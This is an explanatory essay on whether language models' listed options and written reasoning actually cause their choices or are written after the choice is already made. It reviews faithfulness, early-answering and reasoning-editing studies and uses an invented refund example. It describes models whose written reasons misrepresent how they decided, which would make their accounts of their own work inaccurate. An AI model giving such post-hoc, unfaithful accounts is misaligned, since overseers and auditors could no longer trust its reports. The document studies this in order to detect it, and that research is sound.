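# Do Language Models Choose by Listing Options, or List Options After Choosing?

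## What it means for a list of options to decide a choice

A language model is a program that takes in a text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Companies use such models to make decisions as well as to write prose: to route a request, pick a software tool or deal with a customer's complaint. Some of these systems ask the model for a decision record, a structured output that lists options, then states a choice, and often adds a confidence. A support agent handling a damaged parcel might write this one, after a complaint that came with two photos:

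```
Options:
  1. Refund: quick for the customer, but the shop loses the sale
  2. Replace: keeps the sale, but takes another week
  3. Escalate: a person decides, but more slowly
  4. Ask for details: little to gain, since photos are attached
Choice: refund
Confidence: 0.8
```

The record reads as if the model compared four options and chose the refund. The model may have worked that way. It may also have been heading for a refund from the moment it processed the complaint, and written the other three lines only because the format required them. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) ask whether reasoning models think first and then decide, or decide first and then think. If the list played no part in the decision, an auditor who wants to know why the customer got a refund learns little from it, and a designer who asks for longer lists may not get better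 decisions.

Designers rely on written order to make a model decide first and assess its confidence afterward. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) describes a grading system in which a small model gives a score and then a confidence. Its designers named the last field "3_Confidence" so that the number would keep the fields in sequence, and they write that this placement "ensures the LM commits to its decision before assessing uncertainty". The field name fixes the order of the text, but not necessarily the order of the computation.

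### How the model writes the record

The small pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In Qwen3.8-27B, which has 64 layers, each list holds 5,120 numbers, according to *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026), a paper on models built for choosing among options. The last layer turns the activations at the final token into a score for each of about 248,000 possible next tokens, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Under greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same record each time. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs on one complaint can end in different choices. Either way, the program adds the new token to the text and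 repeats the step.

While the network processes a token, it can use every earlier token but no later one. When the model writes "refund" in the choice field, it can therefore use both the complaint and the four option lines. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, they point out that a model could use that text, the prompt, or both. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, note that the reasoning comes before the answer but that "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one".

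The model cannot draw on later tokens, so it writes the refund line before it can use the replace line. It cannot compare all four written options until the list is nearly complete. Any earlier comparison rests on the complaint and whatever candidates the network has worked out internally. Allahyar and colleagues consider this restriction harmful for decisions and remove it from 16 of their network's layers, so that the tokens of each option can draw on those of every other. With this change, their model can no longer write text.

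Cutting the direct route from prompt to choice also fails to isolate the list's effect. *CASE* (2026), a method for making answers depend on the written reasoning, uses a mask that stops the answer from drawing directly on the instruction. The paper's proof covers only that direct path, so whatever the reasoning already encodes about the instruction still reaches the answer. A model that leans towards a refund from the start may describe refunds in the most favourable terms, and a choice based purely on the list would then reproduce that leaning.

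### Notation

Here x is the prompt, L is the list and c is the choice. P(c | x) is the probability of each choice when an experimenter makes the model answer immediately, without first writing a list. *LLM-as-Jev* (Allahyar et al., 2026) does this by starting the model's reply with "Best answer: [" and computing the probability that each option number comes next. Its teaching example is a damaged parcel, with the four options already in the prompt, and it gives 0.64 for refund, 0.21 for replace, 0.11 for escalate and 0.04 for asking for more information. These numbers are only illustrative, but they can serve as example values of P(c | x).

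P(c | x, L) is the same distribution once the list is in place. If the experimenter swaps L for another list L′ and leaves the prompt alone, the effect on a given choice is

P(c | x, L′) − P(c | x, L).

Bao and colleagues write the corresponding quantity for reasoning and answers with the operator "do", which marks a variable that the experimenter sets rather than observes. Comparing records from different complaints can't replace this intervention, because a shattered vase will tend to produce both a list that favours a refund and a refund, whether or not the list led to the refund.

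The probability that a model given prompt x writes list L and then choice c is P(L, c | x) = P(L | x) · P(c | x, L). *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) gives this factorisation for reasoning and answer. It holds for every model that writes the list first, even one for which P(c | x, L) is the same for every L, so it doesn't show that the list affects the choice.

Many experiments report a flip rate, the share of cases in which an intervention changes the final choice. This rate can miss a real effect or show one where there is none. Suppose a new list lowers the probability of refund from 0.64 to 0.40 and raises replace to 0.35. Under greedy decoding the choice is still refund, so the flip rate is zero even though the list had a large effect. Under sampling, the choice can change without any intervention. With the four probabilities above, two independent runs disagree about 53% of the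 time. An experiment that samples therefore needs an unedited re-ask, a repeat of the request with nothing changed, to measure how often this happens.

The 0.8 in the record is text that the model writes after the choice, not one of these probabilities. In GLiDE, confidence means the computed probability of the top option, so an application can pass cases below a threshold to a person and act on the rest. A shop that applies such a threshold to the written 0.8 assumes that written numbers behave like computed probabilities.

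### Four causal structures

The list may decide the choice, as it appears to. With such a deciding list, the model compares the options using what it wrote about each one, and chooses based on that comparison. At the other extreme is an inert list, where the model chooses first and the list changes nothing. The model would have written "refund" after any list, or with no list at all.

A revisable preference falls between these cases: the model leans one way before it writes, but the text can still change its choice. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a small study, offers a possible example. Jo asked the open model Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so the right answer is to drive. Of 210 runs, 194 ended in "walk" and only 10 in "drive". Jo then used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, on six of the runs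 that ended correctly. Just before the answer appeared, the second model gave "walk" for five of the six. Jo takes this as consistent with a default that long reasoning occasionally overrides. Jo calls the evidence preliminary, and six runs are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

The remaining structure is a menu, in which the list fixes what is available and does nothing else. *Gacha Decoding* (2026), a method for getting more varied stories and images, contains a pure case. The model writes a list of at least 32 options for some feature of the story, and a random number generator outside the model picks one, each with equal probability. What the model wrote about an option cannot affect its chances, but an option that is missing from the list has none. When the model itself does the choosing, the simplest menu keeps the original preferences and rescales them to whatever is listed:

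P(c | x, L) = P(c | x) ÷ (the sum of P(c′ | x) over all options c′ in L).

Take refund off the parcel list and this gives replace 0.58, escalate 0.31 and asking for details 0.11.

| Structure | Forced choice without a list | Rewrite the merits of the options | Delete refund from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding list | Need not be refund | Choice follows the new merits | Best remaining option on the written merits |
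| Inert list | Refund | No change beyond the re-ask rate | Still refund |
| Revisable preference | Refund | Weak edits do nothing, strong ones flip the choice | Another option, unless the preference is strong enough to bring refund back |
| Menu | Refund, if it is the model's favourite | No change beyond the re-ask rate | Next option in the original order of preference |

No single column tells all four apart. Only deleting an option distinguishes an inert list from a menu. A strong rewrite changes the choice with either a deciding list or a revisable preference, and only the forced choice hints at which one is present. That hint is weak in easy cases, because if a refund is plainly the best option, a model that compares the options and one that never does will both choose it, with or without a list.

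Bao and colleagues tested a similar set of structures on chain of thought, mostly in arithmetic and logic problems. When they replaced numbers in GPT-3.5's reasoning on grade-school word problems with random digits, accuracy fell from 0.742 to 0.018, as expected if the reasoning decides the answer. On long additions, the same change lowered accuracy only from 0.782 to 0.764. Adding a sentence to the prompt that suggested a wrong sum, while keeping the reasoning the same, cut accuracy to 0.228. Across 24 pairings of a model with a task, the most common pattern was that both the prompt and the reasoning influenced the answer, which happened in 10 pairings. The reasoning alone influenced it in only four. Their scheme has no counterpart to the menu, because the steps of a sum do not define which answers are available.

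Those models date from 2023. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, repeated the analysis with DeepSeek-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and found that only the reasoning influenced the answer in five of six tasks. But for GPT-4, which appears in both papers, the two analyses assign different structures to two of the six tasks they share. The labels depend on the details of the test as well as the model, and on whether an effect reached statistical significance. Fu and colleagues think that real behaviour is most likely a mixture of reasoning and explaining, and there is little reason to expect decision records to be less mixed.

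### Predictable, settled, unfaithful

Three claims about the parcel record sound alike and need different evidence.

The choice was predictable early if someone could forecast "refund" before the list existed. A clerk who knows that the shop refunds nine in ten damaged parcels can do this without looking inside the model. Researchers usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the final choice from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information was available to it, but not that the model used it. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, treats this as a basic rule of inference, along with its converse, that a failed probe does not prove the information was absent. Lists make probes harder to interpret because a model about to name an option must somehow encode that name, so a probe may detect the next option rather than the final choice. Han, Kim and Jeon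 (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, found one setting in which probes predicted the upcoming candidate far better than the final answer, and another in which they predicted the final answer better.

The choice was settled early if nothing the model wrote afterward changed it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) offers a strict test for arithmetic, in which the model counts as committed from the point where its forced answer is correct and stays correct at every later point. For a refund, "correct" would become "the same as the final choice". This test covers only the text the model actually wrote, and a choice that stays the same throughout that text can still change if someone else's text replaces it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found this on a task about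 spotting anachronisms. The models seldom needed their reasoning to reach the answer, yet replacing it with misleading reasoning flipped more than half of the answers in every model. Cox and colleagues stress that whether an answer forms early is a separate question from whether later text can override it. A choice is pre-committed if the model settles it before writing the options and it influences the final choice, even if a different list could have changed it.

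A list is unfaithful if it misrepresents the process that produced the choice. It is post-hoc if the model writes it after the choice is already settled internally, wherever the list appears on the page. Lanham and colleagues note that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that other reasoning can be unfaithful, so an early choice doesn't prove that the list is unfaithful, though people often infer this. In the parcel example, a model might settle on a refund because the photos prove the damage and a refund is quick, then write a list that gives exactly those reasons. Or writing the list might tip the choice toward a refund only because that option came first, while the list gives speed as the reason. Lanham and colleagues do think post-hoc text has more ways of being unfaithful, because it wasn't needed to reach the answer, but this is grounds for suspicion rather than proof.

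### Supplied and self-written options

The four options in the parcel record are self-written, meaning that the model thought them up itself. Supplied options are in the prompt before the model writes anything, as walking and driving are in Jo's question. Most experiments use supplied options. Lanham and colleagues used eight multiple-choice tasks and stopped the reasoning at various points to see whether the answer still changed. Cox and colleagues gave their models two answers, A and B. These researchers cut or rewrote reasoning about options the model already had, and neither group asked the model to list its own.

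The difference affects every quantity in the notation. When the experimenter supplies the options, x contains the whole menu, so P(c | x) covers a fixed set of choices and the network can compare them before it writes a word. When the model writes its own options, a forced choice may produce an answer that no list would have contained, such as a partial refund, and the experimenter has to decide whether that counts as a match. The list also varies from run to run, so L is a result of the model's behaviour as well as a possible cause of its choice.

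A preference can also affect a choice by keeping options off the list. A model that leans towards a refund may never write down "send a courier to inspect the parcel", so even a careful final comparison would leave that option out. *Learning to Formalize* (2026) makes the general point that a system that picks from a list can only consider what is on it, however well it ranks the options. An experiment that supplies the options cannot detect this influence, because the experimenter has already decided which ones to include.

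So a finding that models settle multiple-choice answers early does not apply directly to the parcel record. Models may settle early less often there, since a model given no options has to come up with candidates before it can prefer one. That step may be small for a routine complaint, because refund and replacement are stock responses that appear many times in any model's training data, but the list could influence the choice more in an unusual case, where the options are less obvious.

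## Stopping the output early and forcing a choice

An experimenter can find out where a model is heading by cutting its output short and making it choose at once. One forced early choice shows what the model would pick at that point, and a series of them shows when the final choice first appears and whether it stays. For the parcel record, the procedure has four steps:

1. Let the model write the whole record, and keep both the list and the final choice.
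2. Make five copies of the text. Cut one before the first option, one after each of options 1, 2 and 3, and one after the full list.
3. Add an answer prefix to the end of each copy, in this case "Choice:".
4. Record the option that the model names next, or the probability of each option.

The prefix should leave the model nothing to write except the choice. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, first tell the model to answer in a fixed format, then use the opening of that format as the prefix. The prefix stops just before the answer letter in multiple-choice questions, and just before the tool's name when the model has to pick a software tool. In the parcel record, the model would write "Choice:" after the full list anyway, so the last forced choice is an ordinary one. The earlier cuts are less natural because the record jumps from an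 unfinished list to a choice.

To record the probability of an option that the model can express in several ways, the experimenter has to combine the wordings. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, do this for an answer a and the text so far, s, by computing

P(a | s) = (the sum of p(w | s) over all wordings w of a) ÷ (the same sum over the wordings of every answer).

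Here p(w | s) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in w, so longer wordings tend to score lower. Zhang and colleagues accept this as part of what they are measuring. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) instead averages the log-probabilities over the tokens of each answer. The two methods could give different top answers when the options differ in length, as "refund" and "ask for details" do.

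The copies have to stay separate, because a forced choice left in the text can influence the next one. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, gave models puzzles with several correct solutions. When they left an earlier answer in the conversation, one model's share of that answer rose by 15 percentage points if it was the greedy answer, and by 33 if it was a sampled alternative. Letting the model continue from each cut under greedy decoding doesn't work either. As Zhang and colleagues prove, it would reproduce its original ending, so the answer would look settled from the start.

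The first cut is harder to use when the model writes its own options. Before the model has numbered them, "2" doesn't refer to anything, so the experimenter must ask for the option's name, and the model may word the same option differently. Datta and colleagues had this problem with search queries that the model wrote itself. They turned each query into a vector and counted two queries as the same if their cosine similarity, which measures how closely the vectors point the same way, was at least 0.9. A rule like this might count "refund" and "partial refund" as the same choice, even though a shop would treat them differently.

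### From forced choices to a trajectory

The table follows the parcel record through its cuts. All the numbers are invented.

| Cut | Refund | Replace | Escalate | Ask for details | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0, before the list | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.05 | Refund |
| A1, after the refund line | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | Refund |
| A2, after the replace line | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.04 | Replace |
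| A3, after the escalate line | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.03 | Refund |
| A4, after the full list | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.02 | Refund |

The sequence A0, A1, ..., An is the answer trajectory. Datta and colleagues count a switch wherever two neighbouring answers differ, and define the last switch index as

t* = the largest i for which A_i ≠ A_(i+1), or −1 if the answer never changes.

The parcel record has two switches, from refund to replace and back, and t* is 2, so the final choice is in place from A3 onward. The first forced choice also matches the final one, so a test that compared only A0 with A4 would miss both switches. In general, the share of cases with no switch can't exceed the share in which the first and last choices match.

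Models often change their answer briefly and then change back. Datta and colleagues call a change that reverses within three steps a transient flip, and Qwen3-4B, the smallest model they tested, made an average of 2.0 per multiple-choice question and 3.4 per numeric question. To filter these out, they use a rule called hold-for-k, which accepts a new answer only when it has appeared at k consecutive cuts. With k = 2, the single "replace" in the parcel record disappears and t* becomes −1.

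Datta and colleagues cut after every sentence of long reasoning texts, where this smoothing rule loses little. A list of four options gives only five forced choices, so smoothing can remove a real change. If the trajectory is refund, refund, refund, replace, replace, smoothing with k = 3 gives refund throughout, although the model chose to replace the parcel. For short lists, it is safer to report the raw trajectory and use unedited re-asks to estimate how much of the movement is noise.

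### How often the answer changes

The test comes from Lanham and colleagues, who called it early answering. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question. The samples averaged four sentences, about the length of the parcel list. They cut each sample off after its first sentence, then its second, and so on, and asked for the single most likely answer each time. They plotted the share of these forced answers that matched the model's final answer against the amount of reasoning kept. They then measured the area over this curve, which is zero if the model gives its final answer at every cut.

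The area ranged from 0.02 on easy grade-school science questions to 0.44 on algebra word problems. The reasoning changed the answer in more than 60% of the algebra cases, but in less than 10% of cases on each of the three science sets. The model scored between 82% and 96% on the science sets without any reasoning, so much of the stability may come from questions it could answer immediately.

Changing an answer did not reliably improve it. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, the area was 0.26, the second highest, but reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. A list could likewise change which customers get refunds without making the decisions better.

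That model wrote a few sentences, but Datta and colleagues repeated the test on models trained to reason at length: four Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of reasoning effort. They collected 500 reasoning texts for numeric problems and 1,000 each for multiple-choice, search and tool-selection tasks. The numeric problems had one-token answers. The multiple-choice prompts supplied the correct answer and three wrong ones. In the search task, the model had to write a query, and in the tool-selection task, it had to pick one tool from a supplied set.

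| Task | No switch, Qwen3-4B (raw / smoothed) | No switch, all six set-ups (raw) | Tokens after the last switch, Qwen3-4B (smoothed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% / 67.0% | 50–68% | 867 |
| Numeric answer | 19.4% / 23.5% | 8–31% | 1,193 |
| Search query | 53.5% / 63.0% | 54–88% | 107 |
| Tool selection | 97.7% / 98.8% | 87–99% | 856 |

Averaged over the tasks, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries and wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. Both figures fit the smoothed trajectories. Weighting the raw figures by the number of texts in each task gives a rate of about 37%. Both averages depend heavily on the mix of tasks, since the raw rate is about 2% for tool selection and 81% for numeric problems.

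Tool selection looks most like the parcel decision, because the model picks one action from a short menu. In nearly every query, the model named the same tool before any reasoning as it did afterward, which seems like strong evidence that it chose early. But the same result would occur if most requests pointed plainly to one tool. The test was also simplified by supplying the options and using tools that took no arguments. Of the four tasks, only the search queries required the model to compose its own answer. The raw no-switch rate there ranged from 54% to 88% across models and depended on the 0.9 threshold.

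The reasoning still mattered for accuracy. When Datta and colleagues stopped Qwen3-4B before it had begun reasoning, its accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on multiple choice and 60 on numeric problems. For Qwen3-8B, the losses were about 24 and 60 points. Stopping when a probe estimated that the answer had settled saved around 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by less than two points. This suggests that the early reasoning was often necessary for these answers, though much of the later text was not.

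A stable answer can also be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, accuracy was only 5.2%, yet the answer never changed in 39% of cases. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, accuracy was 72.7%, and the answer never changed in only 27% of cases. If a shop treated an unchanging choice as a sign of confidence and had a person review only the cases where the choice changed, it could let many bad decisions through.

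### Strong early preferences that do not last

The trajectory records which option leads, but the size of the lead might matter more. A model that gives a refund a probability of 0.95 before listing the options seems much closer to a decision than one that gives it 0.62. The evidence on this is mixed, and the result seems to depend on the kind of task.

Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct whether the sum of four numbers was even. The model had to fill in five lines: two partial sums, the total, whether the total was even or odd, and finally a verdict of yes or no. At every token before the verdict, they computed

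δ = log P(yes | s) − log P(no | s).

A value of 2 means a probability of about 0.88 for yes, and −2 means the same for no. Commitment is the first point at which the eventual answer leads by at least 2 and then keeps the lead until the verdict. On average, commitment came 17 to 20 tokens before the verdict in three versions of this task, and 31 tokens before it in a task that compared two sums. In a replication with stricter templates, it came only 3.5 to 13.7 tokens before the verdict. The fourth line of the original template already gives the parity, so commitment may have come early partly because the text had already stated the answer in other words.

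Their definition can be applied only to a finished text. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rule that an observer could apply while the model was still writing, which was to stop once the preference reached 0.88 and the latest readings favored the same answer. In the basic version of the parity task, this rule stopped the model almost at the first token, and the answer it favored then matched its final answer in 52% of cases. The match rates in the other two versions were 52% and 51%, and guessing would match about half the time. Qwen had a strong preference for yes or no before it had added anything, but that preference barely predicted its eventual verdict. The leading answer switched between yes and no an average of 2.4 to 6.6 times before the verdict, depending on the version.

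The same rule was right 95% of the time in the comparison task. This is probably because the model can often estimate which of two sums is larger without calculating them exactly, whereas it has to work out exact digits to determine parity. A strong preference predicts the outcome only if it is based on relevant evidence. Deciding about a damaged parcel is probably more like the comparison task, because a photo of a smashed vase is good evidence for a refund from the start. A case that depended on whether the complaint arrived within 30 days would be more like the parity task if the model had to count the days in its text.

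Wan and colleagues studied questions where early preferences have more to go on, such as common-sense questions about everyday objects and social situations. They took the probabilities a model gave without reasoning as its prior belief, and measured the strength of that belief by normalised entropy:

H = −(the sum of P(a) × log P(a) over all answers) ÷ log n,

where n is the number of answers. H is 0 when one answer has all the probability, and 1 when every answer is equally likely. For the invented parcel probabilities before the list, it is 0.74, which is a weak belief. If refund had 0.94 and the others 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, it would be about 0.21.

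In their main case, Mistral-7B answering common-sense questions, the model's strong beliefs tended to stay the same after reasoning, even when they were wrong, while weak beliefs changed more. When its belief was strong, the model also wrote less, focusing on explaining the answer its reasoning supported and doing less to reject the alternatives. Wan and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that support existing beliefs. The finding makes it more plausible that a model leaning towards a refund would write a list that favours refunds. However, these are correlations in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the experimenters supplied the answer choices.

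To test how often models would keep a belief when given reasoning against it, they then gave each of two models reasoning that the other had written for a different answer. Models with strong prior beliefs still followed the other's reasoning in 38% to 51% of cases. Those with weak prior beliefs followed it more often, in 57% to 83% of cases.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, ran a more direct test on GPT-OSS-20B. The model moved through a small grid, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each turn it reasoned in text and then went left, right, up or down. The researchers forced a move at more than 98,000 points in the reasoning for 1,276 decisions. In the first tenth of the text, the move the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing. By the final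 quarter, the average was 0.92.

The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the text, after an average of six switches. When the researchers could identify a stated decision in the text, it almost always came later, by a median of 523 tokens. Okcu and colleagues relate this to other work on models that settle before they finish writing, including *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana and colleagues, 2026). But these moves look much less pre-committed than the tool choices that Datta and colleagues studied, because the model seems to have used the first half of its text to decide.

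They then tried to overturn the preference with one sentence. At 240 points, they added a statement that the second most likely move was correct and immediately forced the model to choose a move. The analysis covers the 201 cases in which the suggested move was not the one the model eventually made.

| Probability of the eventual move before the sentence | Forced choice switched to the suggested move |
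|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases across all levels of probability, so adding text does not by itself explain the effect. The sentence that asserted a conclusion usually changed even a preference of 0.95 or more. But it gave no reason for the conclusion, and the model had no chance to reason further and reject it. The result shows that the model's current preference was easy to override, but it does not show that an honest comparison of the moves would have affected that preference. If the parcel record contained the line "Replacement is the correct option", a switch to replacement might be mere compliance.

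In another test, they combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. The forced choice favoured the move that went with the borrowed reasoning, with average probabilities of 0.60 to 0.67, against 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that went with the prompt. This held even when they borrowed only the first tenth of the reasoning. Early text can therefore strongly influence the choice, possibly because the model describes its position in the grid there. A first option that misstates the customer's complaint might similarly distort the choice.

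### When the model has no early answer to give

These tests assume that an immediate answer is at least a possible answer. This assumption can fail when the answer has several parts that must fit together. In Hou and Tang's main task, a model assigns five entities to five values while respecting a list of exclusions. Each puzzle has two, four or six correct solutions, all known in advance.

The models strongly favoured one solution per puzzle. In puzzles with six solutions, the favourite made up 58% to 72% of valid answers, compared with about 26% expected if the model chose evenly. The models could still find the other solutions. When added facts ruled out all but one, the models gave the remaining solution in at least 95% of attempts on average.

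Hou and Tang could often predict a model's most frequent valid answer before it wrote anything. Their rule predicts the first complete solution found by a search that starts with the entity that has the fewest permitted values and tries values in the order given. On new puzzles, the rule was right in 63% to 69% of presentations for the three main models, compared with 21% for uniform random guessing. They present the rule as a description of the answers and don't claim that the model searches this way internally.

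When the models had to fill in the solution immediately, with no written reasoning, the share of valid answers fell by 57 to 86 percentage points. They mostly could not produce a correct solution, let alone their usual one. The comparison is imperfect, because the forced version also limited the answer to 48 tokens and changed how it began. Still, it is a clear case of an outcome that an outsider can predict but the model has to work out in text. The same may be true of other decisions with interlocking parts, such as a delivery schedule for twenty parcels, whereas a choice between a refund and a replacement needs only one word.

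In one side experiment, Hou and Tang asked models to enumerate the solutions of a puzzle and then choose one at random, which is close to having the model write its own list of options. They measured variety as the effective number of solutions as a percentage of all correct ones, which reaches 100% when the answers are spread evenly. Enumerating first raised variety by 20 and 23 points in two models but lowered it by 10 in the third. Telling models to choose at random without enumerating changed it by two points at most. Writing the candidates out therefore seems to have affected which one the model gave, though whether variety rose or fell depended on the model. One of the two models that gained variety also lost 19.9 points of validity. Hou and Tang caution that enumerating changes how the model solves the puzzle, so the two instructions are not strictly comparable.

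### What a matching early choice can show

Suppose an experimenter runs the parcel test on 200 complaints, and the choice forced before the list matches the final choice in 140 of them. These numbers are invented too. A 70% match sounds like evidence that the model usually decides first. But if 110 of the final choices are refunds, someone who guesses "refund" every time will be right 55% of the time without knowing anything about the model. The early choice closes only a third of the gap between that guess and a perfect score:

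(0.70 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55) = 0.33.

The cases that did not end in a refund are more informative. If the early choice matched 95 of the 110 refunds, it matched 45 of the other 90 decisions, or half. A stricter comparison would use a simple rule based on the complaint, such as refunding whenever there are photos. If that rule also matched 70% of the decisions, the early choice's match rate would show that the cases are predictable, but nothing specific to the model's early state.

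The 60 mismatches also need a baseline. If the experimenter samples the model's answers, and asking again without any edits changes the choice in 15% of cases, about 30 changes would be expected even without stopping the output early, and only the mismatches beyond those 30 would be evidence that the list affected the choice.

Even a match well above these baselines does not prove that the model settled early, because it can reach the same choice in two different ways. Forced to answer at once, it might choose a refund because that is the usual response to a damaged parcel. After listing the options, it might compare speed with cost and choose a refund again. The list would have contributed to the second choice, but the test would show no change. Harder cases help, especially those where the obvious choice is wrong, like the question about walking or driving to the car wash. If the model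 gives the obvious answer when forced to choose at once but abandons it after writing its options, the test can detect the difference.

The forced answer may also reflect the interruption more than the model's preference. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of scoring the same moments in the parity and comparison tasks, one using only the answer word and one using a whole answer line. The two methods gave the same top answer in nearly every case for two versions of the template, but in only 89% and 92% of cases for the other two. Okcu and colleagues found that the move forced at the end of the reasoning always matched the model's actual move. This is a useful check on the prefix, but only at the end of the reasoning, where forcing an answer is least unusual.

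Stopping partway through the list can also bias the forced choice. After the first option, the parcel record contains only a refund, so the most natural way to continue after "Choice:" is to choose the refund. In the invented trajectory, "replace" takes the lead just after the model has written about it. The model could be responding to the option's merits or to having just named it. An experimenter can check by collecting records that list the options in different orders. If the forced choice keeps following the latest option, it reflects the option's position in the list.

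Cutting the list also removes information. The replace line includes the estimate that a new parcel would take another week. If the model chooses differently at A0, without that estimate, the change could come from the missing fact, the missing option or a comparison the model could not write. The extra tokens also give the network more steps of computation. Lanham and colleagues tested whether this alone helps by replacing the reasoning with rows of dots of similar length, and accuracy did not improve on any task. Their model predates those trained to reason at length, so the result may not hold for current models.

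An experimenter can rule out missing options as the cause of a changed choice by keeping all four option names at every cut and removing only the comments beside them. This is easy when the prompt supplies the options. When the model writes its own, the experimenter has to copy the names from the finished record and place them before the cut. This gives the model options it had not yet written, which may change the preference the test is meant to measure.

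## Editing what is written about the options

Cutting a list short removes both facts and options, so it is hard to tell which loss changed the choice. An experimenter can instead keep the whole list and change one claim in it. In the parcel record, the line about replacement gives one fault, that it "takes another week". If this fault ruled replacement out, changing the line to promise delivery tomorrow should make the model choose replacement more often. If the model would choose a refund whatever the list contained, the change should make no difference.

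Any edit disturbs the text, so the experimenter also needs a version with an irrelevant edit of about the same length in the same line, perhaps a remark about the colour of the box. If L_fix is the list without the fault and L_irr is the list with the irrelevant remark, the effect of the fault is

P(replace | x, L_fix) − P(replace | x, L_irr).

The other baseline is an unedited re-ask, which under greedy decoding should never change the choice.

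### Supplying the fact that a rejected option lacked

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran this kind of test on six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The prompt gives a question and four or six candidate answers, each with a short profile. The model picks one, then identifies the candidate it ruled out and what that candidate's profile lacked. Rastogi adds the missing fact to the profile and asks again.

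One question asks which of two films, *The Hole* (1960) or *Nootrukku Nooru*, had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru* from six candidates. It said that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, a film from 1921, because the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then asked again under five conditions:

| Condition | Edited profile | Added sentence | New choice |
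|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | None | None | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| R1 | *The Hole in the Wall*, the rejected film | The director died in 2010 | *The Hole in the Wall* |
| R2 | *The Hole in the Wall* | An unrelated sentence about a Chilean football season | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| R3 | *The Subterraneans*, a film the model had not mentioned | The director died in 2010 | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| R4 | *The Subterraneans* | The football sentence | *Nootrukku Nooru* |

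The sentence about the director was false, because it came from another candidate's profile with the film's name swapped in. This doesn't invalidate the test, because the model's only stated objection was that the profile lacked this information. After the sentence was added, the model switched its choice and cited the sentence as its reason.

When Rastogi forced a one-letter answer, *The Hole in the Wall* had a probability of 0.055 without an edit, 0.079 with the death date and 0.089 with the football sentence. By this measure, the irrelevant football sentence had a slightly larger effect than the relevant death date.

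Rastogi used greedy decoding, and the unedited re-ask gave the original choice in all 1,264 cases. Random variation therefore can't explain the changes in the other conditions. The test also needs the irrelevant sentence, because a perfect re-ask rate doesn't show that the model responded to the meaning of an edit.

### A small effect of content and an effect of place

Part A of the main experiment tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with four options, Part B tested three other models with four options, and Part C tested the Part A models with six options. For each comparison, Rastogi counted the discordant pairs, which are the items where the model chose the edited option under only one of the two conditions. The p-values in the table include Holm's correction, which makes the threshold stricter to account for the twelve tests.

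| Comparison | Part A | Part B | Part C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact v irrelevant sentence, at the rejected option (R1 v R2) | 25 v 7, p = 0.021 | 10 v 6, p = 1.0 | 32 v 15, p = 0.149 |
| Missing fact v irrelevant sentence, at an unmentioned option (R3 v R4) | 17 v 6, p = 0.243 | 13 v 4, p = 0.245 | 22 v 5, p = 0.017 |
| Missing fact, at the rejected v an unmentioned option (R1 v R3) | 34 v 18, p = 0.243 | 15 v 18, p = 1.0 | 51 v 25, p = 0.035 |
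| Irrelevant sentence, at the rejected v an unmentioned option (R2 v R4) | 19 v 9, p = 0.349 | 11 v 9, p = 1.0 | 36 v 9, p = 0.0008 |

The best evidence that the stated reason mattered is the first result in Part A. Dividing 25 by 7 gives an odds ratio of 3.57, with a 95% interval from 1.54 to 8.26, and the difference remains whichever of the three models Rastogi leaves out. The odds ratio makes the effect look larger than it is, though, because it ignores all the items where the two sentences had the same result. Part A compared about 380 items, so the missing fact won the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence by

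(25 − 7) ÷ 380 = 0.047,

or about 5 percentage points. In more than nine items out of ten, it made no difference which of the two sentences Rastogi added.

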